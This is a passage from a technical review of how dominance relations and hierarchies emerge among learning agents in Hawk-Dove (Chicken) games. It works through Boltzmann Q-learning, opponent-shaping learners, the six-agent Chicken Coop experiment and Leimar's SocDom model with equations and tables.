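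Dominance gives the pair a higher total than mutual yielding only if T + S is greater than 2R. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Adrian Hutter (2021) used payoffs of T = 40, R = 30, S = 0 and P = −30, so a pair averages 20 per agent under dominance and 30 if both yield. His simplest learners still settled into dominance, because each could earn 10 more by pressing than by yielding when its opponent yielded.

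### How much exploration the relation survives

The learners in the equations above end up pressing always or never. Most reinforcement-learning agents continue to explore. Kianercy and Galstyan (2018), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, studied agents that turn their Q estimates for the two actions into probabilities. The probability of pressing is

1 / (1 + e^(−(Q_hawk − Q_dove)/τ)),

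where τ, the temperature, sets the amount of exploration. At a very high temperature the agent presses half the time whatever its estimates are. Near zero, it almost always takes the action with the higher estimate.

Once learning has settled, the estimates match the average payoffs, so agent 1's Q_hawk − Q_dove equals 5 − 13q. The pair can therefore come to rest only where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (5 − 13q)/τ and ln(q / (1 − q)) = (5 − 13p)/τ.

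One solution always has p = q. From Kianercy and Galstyan's analysis, this symmetric point is stable if

13p(1 − p) < τ.

The left side measures how strongly a change in one agent's behaviour affects the other's, and a high enough temperature keeps that effect from building up. The two sides are equal at a temperature of about 3.2, where both agents press about 44% of the time. Above this critical temperature, the agents keep pressing equally often. Below it, the symmetric point is unstable, and the pair moves to one of two mirror-image solutions in which one agent presses more than the other. Solving the equations at four temperatures gives the following results.

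| Temperature | One agent presses | The other presses | Their payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 45% | −1.27 and −1.27 |
| 3 | 66% | 24% | 0.79 and −2.14 |
| 2 | 91% | 3% | 4.10 and −2.04 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.04% | 4.96 and −1.99 |

The two agents diverge gradually as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 3, their rates of pressing differ by only 0.42, so the pair would not meet the threshold of 0.55 that Rachum and colleagues use to count a pair as settled. As the temperature falls from 3 to 1, the dominant agent's payoff rises by more than 4 points, while the subordinate's hardly changes because it has fewer fights but also wins less often.

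The critical temperature is in the same units as the payoffs, so doubling every payoff would double it. If a programmer starts training with a lot of exploration and then reduces it, the two agents could behave alike for a long time before they split.

Kianercy and Galstyan assume in their equations that an agent updates its value estimates for both actions equally fast, but they point out that an ordinary Q-learner rarely updates the value of an action it rarely takes. A subordinate that almost never presses would therefore be slow to learn that the dominant agent had begun to yield, which probably makes real dominance relations more persistent than the equations predict.

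### Two agents that had to pass each other

In matrix games, the programmer supplies the actions "hawk" and "dove". Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found hawk-like and dove-like behavior in a task where agents could only move around. Two agents started at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each had to reach the opposite side. In one version they faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at a right angle. An agent received a reward for reaching its target edge, a large penalty for a collision or for leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each move, and its input showed both agents' positions and its own target.

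One agent learned to go straight to its target, while the other learned to step aside when they faced each other and to wait when their paths crossed. The starting positions were symmetric, and the roles depended on which agent happened to find the reward first. That agent then straightened its route to reduce its step penalties, and the other had to learn with the first agent coming straight at it.

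Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected a symmetric solution in which both agents shared the detour equally. They explain the result with three rewards: the highest for going straight while the other avoids, a middling one for avoiding, and a very low one for colliding. An agent that avoids gets the same reward whatever the other does, so R equals S and the game isn't quite Chicken as defined earlier. It has the same two stable outcomes, though, because each agent's best reply is still to do the opposite of the other.

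The experiment supports the idea that unequal roles can emerge even when agents aren't given a ready-made choice between pressing and yielding. It is weaker evidence about how reliably this happens, because Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many pairs they trained or how often each agent took the straight route.

### What decides which agent presses

In the gradient equations, when both agents learn at the same speed, the one that presses more at the start always ends up dominant. Hutter's simplest learners behaved similarly. He drew their initial parameters at random from a narrow range, and small differences in those parameters determined which learner would press.

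Learning faster can be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on how often the agents press at the start. Suppose both start by pressing half the time. This is more than 5/13, so each does better by pressing less. The faster learner backs down first, which makes pressing worthwhile for the slower one, and the slower one becomes dominant. If both start by pressing a fifth of the time, each does better by pressing more, and the faster learner becomes dominant because it increases its pressing first.

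Poland and Hutter's results fit the second case. They matched AIξ with a slower learner, "Follow or Explore" (FoE), which tries out 16 fixed rules and gradually favours those that have earned high payoffs. At first FoE acts almost at random. With their payoffs of T = 4, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, pressing earns more than yielding unless the opponent presses more than two-thirds of the time, so pressing was a good reply to FoE's early play. AIξ quickly learned to press, and FoE ended up yielding. In a minority of runs, FoE happened to press enough early on that AIξ yielded instead. With this section's payoffs, pressing against a random opponent earns 1.5 points less than yielding, so a fast learner would probably have become the subordinate.

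A persistent learner can do better than one that learns faster and plans ahead. Poland and Hutter also programmed a stubborn opponent that yielded only after the other player had pressed three times in a row. AIξ never pressed that many times in a row and learned to yield. It became dominant against a less stubborn opponent, which yielded after two presses. FoE learned much more slowly but explored more thoroughly, and it came to dominate even the stubborn opponent.

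### Learners that anticipate learning

An agent can also take into account that its opponent is learning. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, each agent predicts the opponent's next update and works out how its own behaviour will influence it. In the simple model, agent 1 calculates its payoff as if agent 2 had already moved from q to q + η(5 − 13p), where η says how far ahead it looks. Agent 1's learning equation becomes

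dp/dt = 5 − 13q + η(338p − 39).

At the symmetric equilibrium, an ordinary learner has no incentive to press more or less. The extra term is positive at that point (91η), so the anticipating agent begins to press more. An ordinary opponent then learns to yield, and the anticipating agent can win even if it started slightly behind.

If both agents anticipate, the same term can keep them both pressing. When both always press, each one's rate of change is −8 + 299η, which is positive if η exceeds about 0.027. Each agent then continues to press because it calculates its update as if the other were about to back down. With η = 0.05 and the same starting points and update size as before, both agents are pressing at every meeting within 15 updates, and each gets −10.

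Hutter observed both effects in a setting where agents could also predict each other's actions. He gave all agents the same actual learning rate of 1 and varied the rate each assumed for its opponent. An agent that assumed 3 earned 33.0 on average against one that assumed 1, which earned 9.8. Assuming a still higher rate did not help, and an agent that assumed 10 lost to one that assumed 3 by 39.4 to 1.0. Hutter suggests that predictions become poor when an agent extends its opponent's current direction of learning too far. One successful strategy was to press on regardless of the opponent's predicted action, which he compares to a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

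When both agents assumed a high rate and used a common approximation of LOLA, both went straight, which is the worst outcome. The same happened with SOS, a variant designed to prevent such "arrogant" behaviour. Without the approximation, two LOLA learners with intermediate rates most often both swerved. Anticipation can therefore lead to different outcomes in Chicken, depending on details of the algorithm that look minor.

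Language models can influence an opponent's learning too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated Chicken, rewarding each model for its own payoff. Ordinary learners saw only the rules and the previous round, and updated their policies every 20 rounds. In all ten baseline runs, two ordinary learners reached one of the two unequal equilibria.

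The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which had a longer memory in the form of a running count of all earlier outcomes. The shaper updated only after its opponent had updated five times, so its training rewarded it for the effect of its actions on what the opponent learned. With its longer memory, the shaper steered the ordinary learner towards the equilibrium in which the shaper pressed and the other yielded, an outcome that had previously depended on chance.

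### When agents share or take turns instead

Dominance is only one way for two agents to avoid fighting. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, examined when animals that meet repeatedly would share instead. In their model, two doves split a resource worth 1, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and a fight has a winner and a loser, who each pay a cost. Two evenly matched animals can expect a payoff of

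(1 − cost of winning − cost of losing) / 2

from a fight. If the costs add up to less than 1, fighting back is better than yielding, which is worth 0. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma and no longer Chicken. An animal can protect sharing with tit for tat, which means that it shares at first and then copies the other's last move, because it loses nothing by carrying out the threat to fight back. If the costs add up to more than 1, fighting back hurts the animal more than giving in would.

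Hall and colleagues simulated contests between many strategies and looked for those that no rare alternative could displace. With the cost of winning set at 0.1, sharing was stable between animals of similar strength when the cost of losing was 0.2 or 0.6, but only dominance was stable when it was 1.2. In their model the stronger animal presses, whereas chance determines which of two identical learners does.

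The one important exception was a strategy called Grim, which shares until the opponent presses and then always presses. When animals did not know their relative strength, a population that played Grim did well at all three costs, and strategies that fought to find out who was stronger could not invade it. A newcomer's first fight led to permanent fighting, in which it usually lost more than it could gain. This shows that sharing can last if everyone already punishes aggression, but not that two reinforcement learners would discover such a rule from scratch. Hutter's results bear more directly on that question. When his anticipating learners could respond to the previous round, they both swerved more often than in his one-round game.

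With this section's payoffs, the best equal arrangement is to take turns, which gives each agent 1.5 points per meeting and the pair as much in total as dominance does. Agents without memory cannot take turns, because each has only a fixed probability of pressing. If both have the same probability, they can earn at most 0.17 points each per meeting, which happens when each presses in about 12% of meetings. To alternate, they need to remember whose turn it was or share a signal.

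Memory alone is not enough to make two learners alternate, since Garcia Segura and colleagues' ordinary learners saw the result of the previous round but still settled into unequal roles. Poland and Hutter found that AIξ quickly adapted to an opponent that already alternated, but two AIξ agents did not start alternating by themselves in Chicken. They did in Battle of the Sexes, a related game where two players want to meet but prefer different places.

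*How individuals learn to take turns* describes a reinforcement-learning model in which two agents repeatedly choose between two routes and come to alternate. Each agent's choice depends on its previous choice and how well that turned out. The agents coordinate their alternation only if their behaviour is almost deterministic.

To see why randomness is such a problem, suppose each agent always does the opposite of what it did in the last meeting. If they start in different roles, they alternate perfectly. But if the agent whose turn it is to yield presses once by mistake, they fight, then both yield, then fight again, and each averages −5 until another mistake restores the alternation. Under dominance, the same mistake causes one fight, and the subordinate yields again at the next meeting.

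## Chicken Coop: six identical agents form a ranking

In the Chicken Coop experiment of Rachum and colleagues, most populations of six identical agents formed a linear dominance hierarchy, ranked from top to bottom, and the order was rarely the same in different populations. Two identical learners usually end up with one pressing and the other yielding. If each of the 15 pairs in a group of six settled this way independently, the resulting hierarchy would be linear in only 2.2% of groups.

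### The set-up

In each episode, the program divides the six agents into three random pairs, and each pair plays a single round of Chicken with the payoffs from the previous section. Each agent sees only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5, and has no memory of earlier rounds. Two agents therefore can't take turns yielding, and agent C can't learn to yield to A by watching A beat B.

The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each agent has its own neural network. All six policies update after every 512 episodes, a period Rachum and colleagues call a generation. Agents train only with members of their own population, so a ranking that forms in one population can't spread to another.

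Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations in this way. No agent had a better algorithm, higher payoffs or more training than the others. The agents differed only by chance, in their networks' initial weights, their pairings and the actions they happened to try.

### From fifteen relations to a rank

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness as the rate at which it presses. The rapport between two agents is the difference between their aggressiveness towards each other, and a pair counts as settled if its rapport exceeds 0.55. The term has little to do with its everyday meaning, since rapport reaches its maximum of 1 when one agent always presses and the other never does.

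Once an agent has settled with all five opponents, it presses against its subordinates and yields to the rest. Each subordinate therefore adds one-fifth to the agent's overall aggressiveness. Rachum and colleagues write 1/N, which would be one-sixth, but an agent never plays against itself. At one-sixth per subordinate, the top agent's aggressiveness would be 0.83 even though it presses in every round. Each subordinate also adds 1.4 points to the agent's average reward, because the agent gets 5 instead of −2 in one-fifth of its rounds.

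| Subordinates | Aggressiveness | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

During training, the agents' aggressiveness moved towards equally spaced levels like these. In some populations each agent had its own level, while in others several agents shared a level and other levels were left empty. In one of four sample populations that Rachum and colleagues describe, agent 4 dominated all the others, agents 1, 3 and 5 formed a cycle below it, agent 0 came fifth and agent 2 came last. Each agent in the cycle had three subordinates, so all three would end up at 0.6, with no agent at 0.8 or 0.4. This hierarchy has the same shape as the invented one with agents A to F used earlier to illustrate the linearity indices.

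### Nearly always a line, but rarely the same one

All 300 populations converged to a dominance hierarchy, according to the conference abstract by Rachum and colleagues. They formed 248 different hierarchies, most of which occurred in only one population and none in more than three. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle. Each of the 17 probably occurred once, because so many cyclic hierarchies are possible. In that case the hierarchy was linear in 283 of the 300 populations, or 94%. If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, it would have been linear in six or seven.

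The other 231 hierarchies were all linear, and there are 720 ways to put six agents in order. If the agents' numbers had no influence on their ranks, every order would be equally likely. The chance that a particular order never came up in 283 populations would then be (719/720)^283, so the expected number of different orders is

720 × (1 − (719/720)^283) ≈ 234.

The observed 231 is well within what chance would produce, since the standard deviation is about 5. The repeats are also consistent with chance. If all orders were equally likely, about five would occur in exactly three populations and, more likely than not, none would occur in four.

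This argument rules out a strong bias but not a mild one. If agent 1 always ranked above agent 2, only 360 orders would be possible and about 196 would appear. But if agent 1 ranked above agent 2 in 60% of populations, the expected number of different orders would be between 232 and 233, almost the same as with no bias. Comparing the average rank of each agent number across the 300 populations would be a more sensitive test.

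On this evidence, the agents' rankings are arbitrary conventions, since any of the 720 possible orders would have worked. When researchers reunited separated cichlid fish, the fish partly restored their old hierarchy, which pointed to some lasting difference between them. Chicken Coop agents have no such built-in difference, yet they form linear hierarchies more consistently than many groups of animals.

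### Why the relations line up

The payoffs can't explain why cycles are so rare. A hierarchy with cycles is just as stable as a linear one, because no agent would gain by changing how it treats any of its opponents. The population also earns the same number of points in both, since every settled pair earns 3 points per meeting whichever agent presses. The agents are equally strong, so differences in strength can't explain it either. Something in how an agent learns must link its relation with one opponent to its relations with the others.

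The neural network is the most likely link between an agent's five relations. An agent uses the same network against every opponent, and only the opponent's number changes in the input. When agent 1 wins by playing hawk against agent 2, the update makes hawk more probable for that input, but it also changes weights that the network uses for the other inputs. Agent 1 may therefore become more likely to play hawk against agents 3, 4 and 5 too. This would be a winner effect, and a fight that lowers its reward would have the opposite effect. A network may also start out leaning slightly towards hawk or dove, which would affect all five relations at once.

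This explanation is an inference. Rachum and colleagues do not examine whether shared weights make their agents' hierarchies linear. They do note that in animals, a fight between two individuals also affects their relations with others, through winner, loser and bystander effects.

A simplified model makes the inference more plausible. Suppose that agent i's probability of pressing against agent j is the sum of a general level, which applies to every opponent, and an adjustment for j alone. Both parts learn by the gradient rule from the previous section and at the same speed. Let x_ij be the amount by which agent i's probability of pressing against j exceeds 5/13, the symmetric equilibrium. As long as these amounts are small,

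dx_ij/dt = −r (x_ji + Σ_k x_ki),

where the sum covers all of i's opponents and r is the rate at which a gap would grow if the pair learned in isolation. The first term comes from the adjustment for j. The second comes from the general level, which rises when i's opponents press less against it on average.

If A presses slightly more against B, B against C and C against A, and each presses equally less in the opposite direction, the deviations of each agent's opponents add up to zero. The general level therefore doesn't change, and the cyclic pattern grows at rate r. If instead some agents press slightly more against everyone and their opponents press slightly less against them, we can write x_ij = 3u_i − u_j, where u_i is a value for agent i and these values add up to zero. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of 3r. A pattern that ranks the agents therefore grows eightfold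 in the time a cyclic pattern takes to double.

Most pairs would then settle according to the agents' general levels, which form a single scale and so can't contain a cycle. A cycle could still occur if it was strong enough early on, because a settled pair is hard to reverse. But PPO is more complicated than this gradient rule, and the amount of sharing in a real network is unlikely to match the model.

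Giving each agent a separate network for every opponent would test the explanation. Each pair would then learn independently, so the share of linear hierarchies should fall from about 94% to about 2%. In SocDom, the model in the next section, a parameter directly sets how much learning carries over between opponents.

### When agents can't tell opponents apart

To test whether the agents need to recognize each other individually, Rachum and colleagues replaced the number identifying an agent's opponent with a random one, with a certain probability. They varied the number's accuracy from 0, where it is meaningless, to 1, where it is always correct, in steps of 0.1, and trained ten populations at each level.

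Greater accuracy in identifying opponents went with higher rapport. Rachum and colleagues conclude that the ability to identify opponents causes dominance hierarchies to form. Since the experimenters set the accuracy, its effect on rapport is causal, but it is less clear what happens to the hierarchy when rapport falls.

At an accuracy of 0, an agent has to treat all its opponents alike. Suppose that every agent either always presses (a hawk) or always yields (a dove). Pressing is better if fewer than 5/13 of an agent's opponents press, which with five opponents means at most one. A hawk therefore does best to keep pressing if there is at most one other hawk, and a dove does best to keep yielding if there are at least two hawks. Both conditions hold only when there are two hawks and four doves.

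Each hawk averages 2 points per round, because it beats four doves and fights the other hawk. It would get −0.4 by yielding. A dove averages −0.8 and would get −1 by pressing. The arrangement is therefore stable, but it consists of two classes rather than a ranking, because the hawks keep fighting each other and the doves all yield to one another. Losing recognition also lowers the population's average reward from 1.5 to 0.13.

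Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of split among 200,000 simulated learners, which played hawk-dove against a new random opponent at every step and could not recognise one another. A single learner playing against itself settled at the symmetric equilibrium and pressed some of the time. The population instead divided into hawks, which nearly always pressed, and doves, which almost never did, with few agents in between. Its average rate of pressing still matched that equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues add that if each agent always met the same opponent, every pair would settle into one hawk and one dove.

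Anticipating an opponent's learning didn't help in this population. Bouteiller and colleagues mixed ordinary learners with learners that used LOLA, which takes the opponent's next update into account, and expected the LOLA learners to become hawks more often. Instead, each kind made up half of the hawks and half of the doves. A LOLA learner can push its opponent into yielding when the same two agents keep playing each other, but among 200,000 agents it is unlikely to meet the same opponent again after influencing it.

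The two-class arrangement is hard to distinguish from a weak hierarchy by rapport alone. Eight of the 15 pairs consist of a hawk and a dove and have a rapport of 1, while the other seven have a rapport of 0. Average rapport is therefore 0.53 even though the agents do not recognise one another. Those eight pairs would also count as dominance relations under the 0.55 threshold, although the hawks press against everyone.

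Noise also lowers rapport when a ranking does exist. Suppose six agents have learned a linear hierarchy, and each sees its opponent's correct number half the time and otherwise sees the number of one of its five opponents at random. The fifth-ranked agent presses only when it sees the sixth's number. When the two meet, it sees that number half the time because the observation is accurate and another tenth of the time by chance, so it presses in 60% of their meetings. Their rapport is 0.6 instead of 1, even though neither agent has changed its policy. Averaged over all pairs, rapport would be 0.73. Some of the correlation that Rachum and colleagues found must therefore reflect mistaken identity rather than a failure to learn the ranking.

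Under the same assumptions, a complete linear hierarchy remains an equilibrium as long as accuracy is above about 0.42. Below that level, the fifth-ranked agent would do better to stop pressing entirely, because the opponent it identifies as the sixth is too often a higher-ranked agent. The lower part of the ranking would therefore break down first. When accuracy was near zero, the populations may also have been slow to split into two clear classes, since a dove gains only 0.2 points per round by yielding instead of pressing. Even after 10,000 steps, it was unclear whether all of Bouteiller and colleagues' learners would end up as constant hawks or doves.

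The rise in rapport is compatible with all of this. Measuring how much recognition a ranking needs would require counting the settled pairs and cycles at each level of accuracy, preferably after training, in a trial where every agent sees the correct number.

### Passing the order to newcomers

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast the population that created it. They trained ten populations until each had a stable hierarchy. From each, they moved zero to four randomly chosen agents into a new population, where untrained newcomers filled the vacant numbers. They trained the newcomers and repeated the procedure 30 times for each combination of original population and number of experienced agents.

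Transmission fidelity is the share of newcomer pairs in which the same number was dominant as in the old hierarchy. For example, if old agent 2 dominated old agent 5, the pair matches when new agent 2 dominates new agent 5. By chance, the fidelity would be 50%. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80%. Four newcomers form six pairs, so the fidelity in a single run can only be a multiple of one-sixth, and the median was presumably five pairs out of six. If the newcomers had ranked themselves in a random order, only one run in six would have matched the old hierarchy in at least five pairs.

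The experienced agents never take part in a contest between two newcomers and can't communicate with either one. They influence the outcome by treating each newcomer as they treated the previous agent with its number. For example, if the experienced agent 3 used to dominate agent 5 and yield to agent 2, it now presses against the new agent 5 and yields to the new agent 2. The new agent 2 learns that pressing is rewarded, while the new agent 5 learns that it leads to fights. When the two newcomers meet, agent 2 is more inclined to press and agent 5 to yield, so their predecessors' relation returns.

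This works only if a newcomer applies what it has learned from agent 3 to other opponents. The newcomers' rewards from playing each other don't depend on agent 3, so if each newcomer used a separate network for each opponent, the fidelity would be 50%. The transplant experiment is therefore good evidence that learning carries over between opponents in Chicken Coop. Carry-over is the main assumption behind the proposed explanation for why cycles are rare, though the experiment doesn't prove that explanation.

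Two experienced agents can pass on only part of a hierarchy. If both dominated the old agents 1 and 4, they press against the new agents 1 and 4 alike, so these newcomers cannot learn from them which should dominate the other. The experienced agents can convey the order of two newcomers only if at least one of them ranked between the old agents with the same numbers. In a linear hierarchy, this is true of half the pairs of newcomers on average. If the newcomers learned all of these relations and settled the rest at random, the mean fidelity would be 75% and the median 83%, or five pairs out of six. The reported 80% is therefore about as high as one could expect. With K experienced agents, the same reasoning gives a mean of (K + 1)/(K + 2), which rises only from 67% for one experienced agent to 83% for four.

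Rachum and colleagues suggest that newcomers could pass the hierarchy on to a third population, and so on indefinitely, so that it no longer depends on particular agents. But errors would probably accumulate. If each transfer preserved 80% of the relations and the errors were independent, 68% would match the original after two transfers and 61% after three, which is not far above chance. Each population would still have a hierarchy, but it would resemble the first less and less. Replacing the agents one at a time would probably preserve more, because each newcomer would meet five experienced agents and every relation would involve at least one agent that had already learned it.

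### Enforcement

An agent that challenges a superior usually gets −10 instead of −2, because the superior presses as well. Rachum and colleagues call this a punishing mechanism, or sanction, and consider every agent above the bottom an independent enforcer of the hierarchy. In the transplant experiment, experienced agents enforce the hierarchy on a newcomer in this way.

The superior's pressing differs from ordinary punishment because it isn't a response to the challenge. Both agents choose at the same time, and the superior would have pressed anyway. The superior also can't retaliate in the next round, because it has no memory of the last one. A challenge lowers the superior's reward by 15 points and the challenger's by only 8, but the superior keeps pressing because its subordinates usually yield.

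Each agent enforces only its own relations, not the hierarchy as a whole. If C challenges B, A neither detects the challenge nor treats C any differently. These relations form a stable ranking because together they cover every pair.

A challenger that resisted often enough could in principle make a superior back down, provided the superior was still learning. Rachum and colleagues describe training only the newcomers in the transplant experiment. If the experienced agents' policies stayed fixed, resistance could not have changed them, and the existing hierarchy had an advantage it would not have in a population where every agent kept learning.

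### Comparisons with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compare their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens, which Ivan Chase and colleagues had observed for two days. Both hens and agents tended to keep their rank, whether high or low. Rachum and colleagues also plot average aggressiveness by rank for both, using only populations with linear hierarchies.

The agents' half of this plot contains little information. In a linear hierarchy where almost every pair has fully settled, the definition of aggressiveness requires values close to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so selecting the linear populations guarantees the equal spacing. The hens' values could have been spaced differently, but a resemblance would not show that hens and agents form their rankings in the same way.

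Cait Williamson and colleagues had observed 20 groups of 12 male mice for 22 days, and Rachum and colleagues trained 30 populations of 12 agents for comparison. For each rank, they calculated rank linearity, the probability that one individual holds the rank alone rather than being tied with others in a cycle. In the sample population where agents 1, 3 and 5 formed a cycle, the first, fifth and sixth ranks are linear, and the second, third and fourth are not. Among both mice and agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle.

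The researchers chose the learning rate for this run, 15 times higher than in the main experiment, to make the agents as similar to the mice as possible. The comparison therefore shows that Chicken Coop can be adjusted to resemble one set of mouse data, not that it predicted the data. The comparison would be more convincing if the same learning rate also reproduced the cycles in groups of another size or species.

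The pattern is also less distinctive than it seems, because a cycle placed at random would rarely include the top or bottom rank. Three tied individuals in a group of 12 can occupy ten different positions, from ranks 1–3 to ranks 10–12. Only one of these includes the top rank, two include the second rank, and three include any given rank from the third to the tenth. With random placement, the top rank would therefore be a third as likely as a middle rank to be part of a cycle. The curves for mice and agents would support a deeper similarity only if they matched more closely than this effect alone would make them.

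### What later work adds

Rachum and colleagues used only PPO and a single training regime in their main experiment, to avoid the confusion of comparing several algorithms. It is therefore unclear how much the result depends on either choice. Stability does depend on the learning rate, since agents changed rank in the preliminary runs at higher rates.

The game also makes dominance relations very likely from the start, because without turn-taking they are the only stable outcomes for a pair. A higher rank always brings more reward, whereas dominant animals may also face harms and risks. Rachum and colleagues propose adding such a drawback to high rank, letting agents belong to several hierarchies at once, and giving them shared goals besides their contests.

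No independent group appears to have published a replication of the six-agent experiment by October 2026. Rachum and colleagues published the same study again in a workshop volume in 2025. Their code is public and has separate commands for the main run, the noise experiment and the transplants, so a replication would require little new programming.

The closest later experiment with neural networks is Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid-crossing task, but it has only two agents, so it can't show whether unequal roles would form a linear hierarchy.

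*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) examines recognition in a different game, where agents choose their partners and then decide whether to cooperate. Agents that knew their opponent's identity could learn to treat each opponent differently. When the only other information they had was the opponent's last action, knowing identities made cooperation harder to establish, because a cooperative agent had to adapt to many opponents, while a defector could profit from exploiting a single one. Agents that saw the opponent's last five or ten actions relied less on identity. In Chicken Coop, a record of past behaviour might likewise replace individual recognition, for example if agents learned to yield to anyone who had pressed often.

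Other recent studies use "hierarchy" differently. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) trains agents to push a box together and measures how strongly each agent's actions depend on the states of the others. These agents share a goal and have nothing to compete for, so one agent's influence over the others is not dominance in the sense of winning contests.

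*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) simulates agents that forage in groups of three, reproduce and pass on their ability to their offspring. More able agents are more likely to lead a group, and a population counts as hierarchical when influence flows mainly in one direction. Stable hierarchies appeared reliably only when random mutations in ability were large enough, while differences in the initial population mattered mainly at the beginning. Agents keep the same ability for life and do not learn from reward. The hierarchies therefore depend on inherited differences that keep arising, which Chicken Coop agents do not have.

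## SocDom: learners that differ in fighting ability

The agents in Chicken Coop are equally strong, so their ranking can't reflect strength. SocDom, a family of simulations named after its program code, gives agents different fighting abilities and lets them learn from contests who is stronger. The zoologist Olof Leimar published the first version in 2021 as a model of animals. He and Redouan Bshary extended it a year later in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*. In the extended version, an agent's rank followed its fighting ability closely but not perfectly.

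Leimar and McNamara give biological reasons for this kind of model. They argue that displays and trial fights are useful only if individuals differ more than slightly in fighting ability, so a model that treats individuals as equal leaves out much of what animals do in a contest. They also doubt that animals use complete probability distributions to work out the odds in complex social situations, as many game-theory models assume, and prefer simpler mechanisms such as reinforcement learning.

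### The preference for pressing

A SocDom contest lasts several rounds, and in each round each agent either presses or yields. The contest ends when one agent has pressed and the other has yielded for a set number of rounds in a row, which indicates dominance, or when both have yielded for a set number of rounds, which counts as a draw. In every round, agent i also sees a cue ξ_ij about its strength relative to opponent j. About half the variation in the cue comes from real differences in fighting ability, and the rest is noise.

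Agent i's preference for pressing against j is

l_ij = f θ_i + (1 − f) θ_ij + γ ξ_ij,

and it presses with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−l_ij)). The weight θ_i is shared, which means that it applies to every opponent, while θ_ij applies only to j. The factor f, between 0 and 1, sets how much the shared weight counts, and γ sets how much the agent relies on the cue. A preference of 0 means that the agent presses half the time.

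An agent that presses receives a perceived reward v, and one that yields receives nothing. If both press, they fight, and each agent i also receives a penalty of about e^(q_j − q_i), where q_i is its own fighting ability and q_j is its opponent's. If their abilities are equal, the penalty is 1, so with v = 0.95 a fight is worth −0.05 to each agent and the game resembles Chicken.

If i is stronger than j by more than −ln v, which is 0.05 in this example, the penalty is smaller than v and i does better by pressing, whatever j does. Only one stable outcome remains, in which i presses and j yields. Fighting ability has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the simulations, so about 94% of randomly chosen pairs differ by more than 0.05. In most pairs, therefore, the payoffs favour one particular agent, which they never do in Chicken Coop.

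### One learning update

SocDom agents use actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The actor is the set of preferences that produce the agent's behaviour, and the critic is the agent's estimate of its expected reward. The difference between the actual reward and this estimate is used to update both (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024, *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*).

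Let δ be the reward minus the estimate, p the probability with which the agent pressed, and α the learning rate. When an agent has pressed, the standard actor-critic rule changes the two weights by

change in θ_i = α f (1 − p) δ

change in θ_ij = α (1 − f) (1 − p) δ.

Suppose agent i has no experience, so its weights and its estimate are zero and it presses half the time. Let f be 0.25, α be 20 and v be 0.95. Agent i meets j, which is stronger by 0.5, and both press. The penalty for i is e^0.5 = 1.65, so its reward is 0.95 − 1.65 = −0.70. Since i's estimate was 0, δ is also −0.70, and α(1 − p)δ is 20 × 0.5 × (−0.70) = −7.

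A quarter of this goes to the shared weight, which falls to −1.75, and three quarters go to the weight for j, which falls to −5.25. The preference for pressing against j becomes 0.25 × (−1.75) + 0.75 × (−5.25), or about −4.4, so after a single round i will press against j only about 1% of the time. For an opponent that i has never met, only the shared weight has changed, so i presses 39% of the time instead of 50%.

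The same round gives j a reward of 0.95 − 0.61 = 0.34. If j started with the same weights, it now presses 90% of the time against i and 55% against a new opponent. The fight changes i's behaviour towards new opponents by 11 percentage points and j's by 5, because it hurts the weaker agent more than it rewards the stronger one.

The critic's prediction for agent i also falls slightly, so an equally bad second round would differ less from that prediction and would change the agent's weights less.

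### How far a defeat carries over

The factor f measures how much an agent generalises across opponents. Suppose losses have lowered an agent's shared weight from 0 to −2, and it meets a new opponent whose cue suggests neither strength nor weakness. It presses with probability 0.45 if f is 0.1 and 0.27 if f is 0.5. This drop in pressing after losses is a loser effect that comes entirely from learning. In the DomWorld model, by contrast, the programmers wrote a rule that makes winning and losing self-reinforcing, as van Haeringen and Hemelrijk describe.

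In the standard update, f determines both how much of an experience goes into the shared weight and how much the shared weight contributes to the preference towards the next opponent. A round with j therefore changes the preference towards any other agent in proportion to f², and the preference towards j itself in proportion to f² + (1 − f)².

| f | Effect on preference towards the same opponent | Effect towards each other opponent | Second as a share of first |
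|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 99% |

In Leimar's 2021 model, very strong winner and loser effects can slow the formation of a hierarchy in larger groups and, in extreme cases, prevent it. The table suggests that this happens because an agent in the middle of a ranking has to press against some opponents and yield to others, but every round against one of them also changes how it treats the rest. In a group of three with f at 0.5, a round with the third agent affects i's preference towards j half as much as a round with j does. In a group of eight, six other agents have this effect, and one round with each of them can shift the preference three times as much as a round with j, outweighing what i has learned about j.

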